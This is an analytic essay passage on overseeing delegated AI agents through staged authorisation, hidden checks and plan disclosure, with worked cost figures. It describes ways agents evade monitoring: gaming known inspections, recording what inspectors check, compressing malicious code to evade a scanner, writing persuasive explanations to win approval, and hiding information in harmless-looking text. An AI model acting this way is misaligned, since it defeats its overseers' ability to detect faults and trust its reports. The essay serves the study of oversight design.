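An owner who can't tell in advance whether the agent is any good can limit how much it controls. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do (its capability) from what the principal permits it to do (its authorisation). The principal can reward good behaviour now with future authorisation, but this works only if the agent values the permission. Withholding land limits the damage whether or not it does, so staged release is a remedy for premise 4 as well as premise 2.

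Starting with a small trial delays the rest of a long-term strategy, which makes the strategy less valuable if it is sound. At a discount rate of 3%, planting all 100 hectares now at $1,000 each is worth about $207,000 after costs if the strategy is sound. Planting 10 hectares now and the other 90 in ten years lowers that to about $159,000. But if the strategy is unsound and produces no timber, the trial limits the owner's loss to $10,000 instead of $100,000, provided that the fault is visible in the trees by year 10.

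On these figures, staging is worthwhile only if the owner thinks there is at least a 35% chance that the strategy is unsound. That threshold rises to 46% if the check in year 10 catches only half of the unsound strategies. An owner who could replace a failed agent and plant the remaining land successfully would have more reason to stage. If an agent's results arrived within a week, each stage would delay the work by at most a week, and staging would be worthwhile at much lower levels of doubt.

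Each stage also gives the agent a deadline by which its results need to look good, a problem Cornelli and Yosha found in venture capital. The owner can respond by using checks the agent has not seen to decide on the next stage.

### Hidden checks

Suppose the hillside has 50 sections of drainage ditch and the agent has neglected 20 of them. An inspector who checks five sections at random has a 93% chance of finding at least one neglected section. If the agent knows in advance which five she will check, it can keep those clear, and her chance falls to zero even though the inspection takes just as long. Tian's analysis supports the related point that better evidence gives the principal more options, but telling the agent everything about how the principal uses that evidence is not necessarily the best policy.

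Random inspection is much weaker against rare faults. If the agent has neglected only one of the 50 sections, five visits have a 10% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance would require 45 visits. Even a surprise check can be a poor guide to the harvest. The agent can't prepare as easily for an unannounced measurement of tree height, but tall trees may still make poor timber.

A hidden check also becomes less effective with use, because the agent may record what the inspector looked at and its successors may read the notes. Using the results to train the agent is worse, because ordinary training against a monitor that misses some bad behaviour favours the behaviour it misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using weak antibiotics. They describe an agent that is penalised when a scanner detects its malicious code, and learns to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises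 it. The owner therefore needs a supply of new checks and should keep some of them out of training.

### Disclosure and the time it takes to read

The owner could require the forest agent to publish its plan and reasons before it acts. Foster and Young found this kind of disclosure necessary for fund managers. An owner who reads that the agent will stop clearing firebreaks can judge that decision before a fire starts. The owner can also compare later decisions with the plan, which may help reveal a change in the agent's objective.

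But somebody has to read and understand the plan. Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions a year that need explaining, and a forester who charges $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each. The reviews cost $5,000 a year, or about $116,000 in today's money over 40 years at a 3% discount rate. That is more than half of the $207,000 that the whole plan is worth. Reviewing a random tenth of the decisions would cost about $12,000 but leave the other 90% unread.

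Tomašev and colleagues call this limit the span of control, an idea from research on human organisations. For AI, it is the number of agents that an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. They add that for tasks with serious consequences, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that it is cheaper to use a human.

Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain an action before the overseer approves it, but note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent may learn to write persuasive explanations. Their loan experiment also showed that a text can look harmless to a monitor while carrying information it was supposed to leave out.

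### The price of judging early

These remedies all work best on strategies that people can evaluate early. MONA favours plans that an overseer understands, a surrogate index favours methods that resemble old ones, and staged release favours species whose faults appear while they are young. Applying the remedies strictly would make the agent easier to trust, but would also rule out some of the strategies that made delegation attractive.

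*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this choice by weighing how closely the agent's values match the principal's against the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to. A principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent whose values match almost perfectly. But delegating one kind of decision can be rational even when the agent is considerably misaligned, if it knows enough more than the principal or can do things the principal can't. People hire financial advisers on this basis, even though they would rather not pay the fees. Restricting an agent in the way described here gives up some of its reach to reduce the harm from misalignment.

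The foundation with $100 million can roughly estimate this tradeoff. After 30 years, it would have $761 million if an unrestricted agent is faithful and earns 7%, but $432 million if the agent steers the investments. If limiting the agent to investments that the foundation's advisers understand prevented steering but lowered the return to 6%, the foundation would have $574 million. The limit would cost $187 million if the agent was faithful, or 36% of the patience premium. On average, it is worth imposing only if the chance of steering is above 57%. If the limit lowered the return by only half a point, that threshold would fall to about 30%.

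A foundation anxious to avoid the worst outcome might accept the limit even with a lower chance of steering the agent. But it can't look up that chance or the return it would give up, since both depend on strategies that nobody has yet seen through to the end. It may also give up more than it expects. If Shleifer and Vishny are right that assets sell at a bigger discount when their value takes years to show, part of the patience premium is a reward for buying without early evidence. A foundation that buys only what it can judge within a few years would give up that part first.
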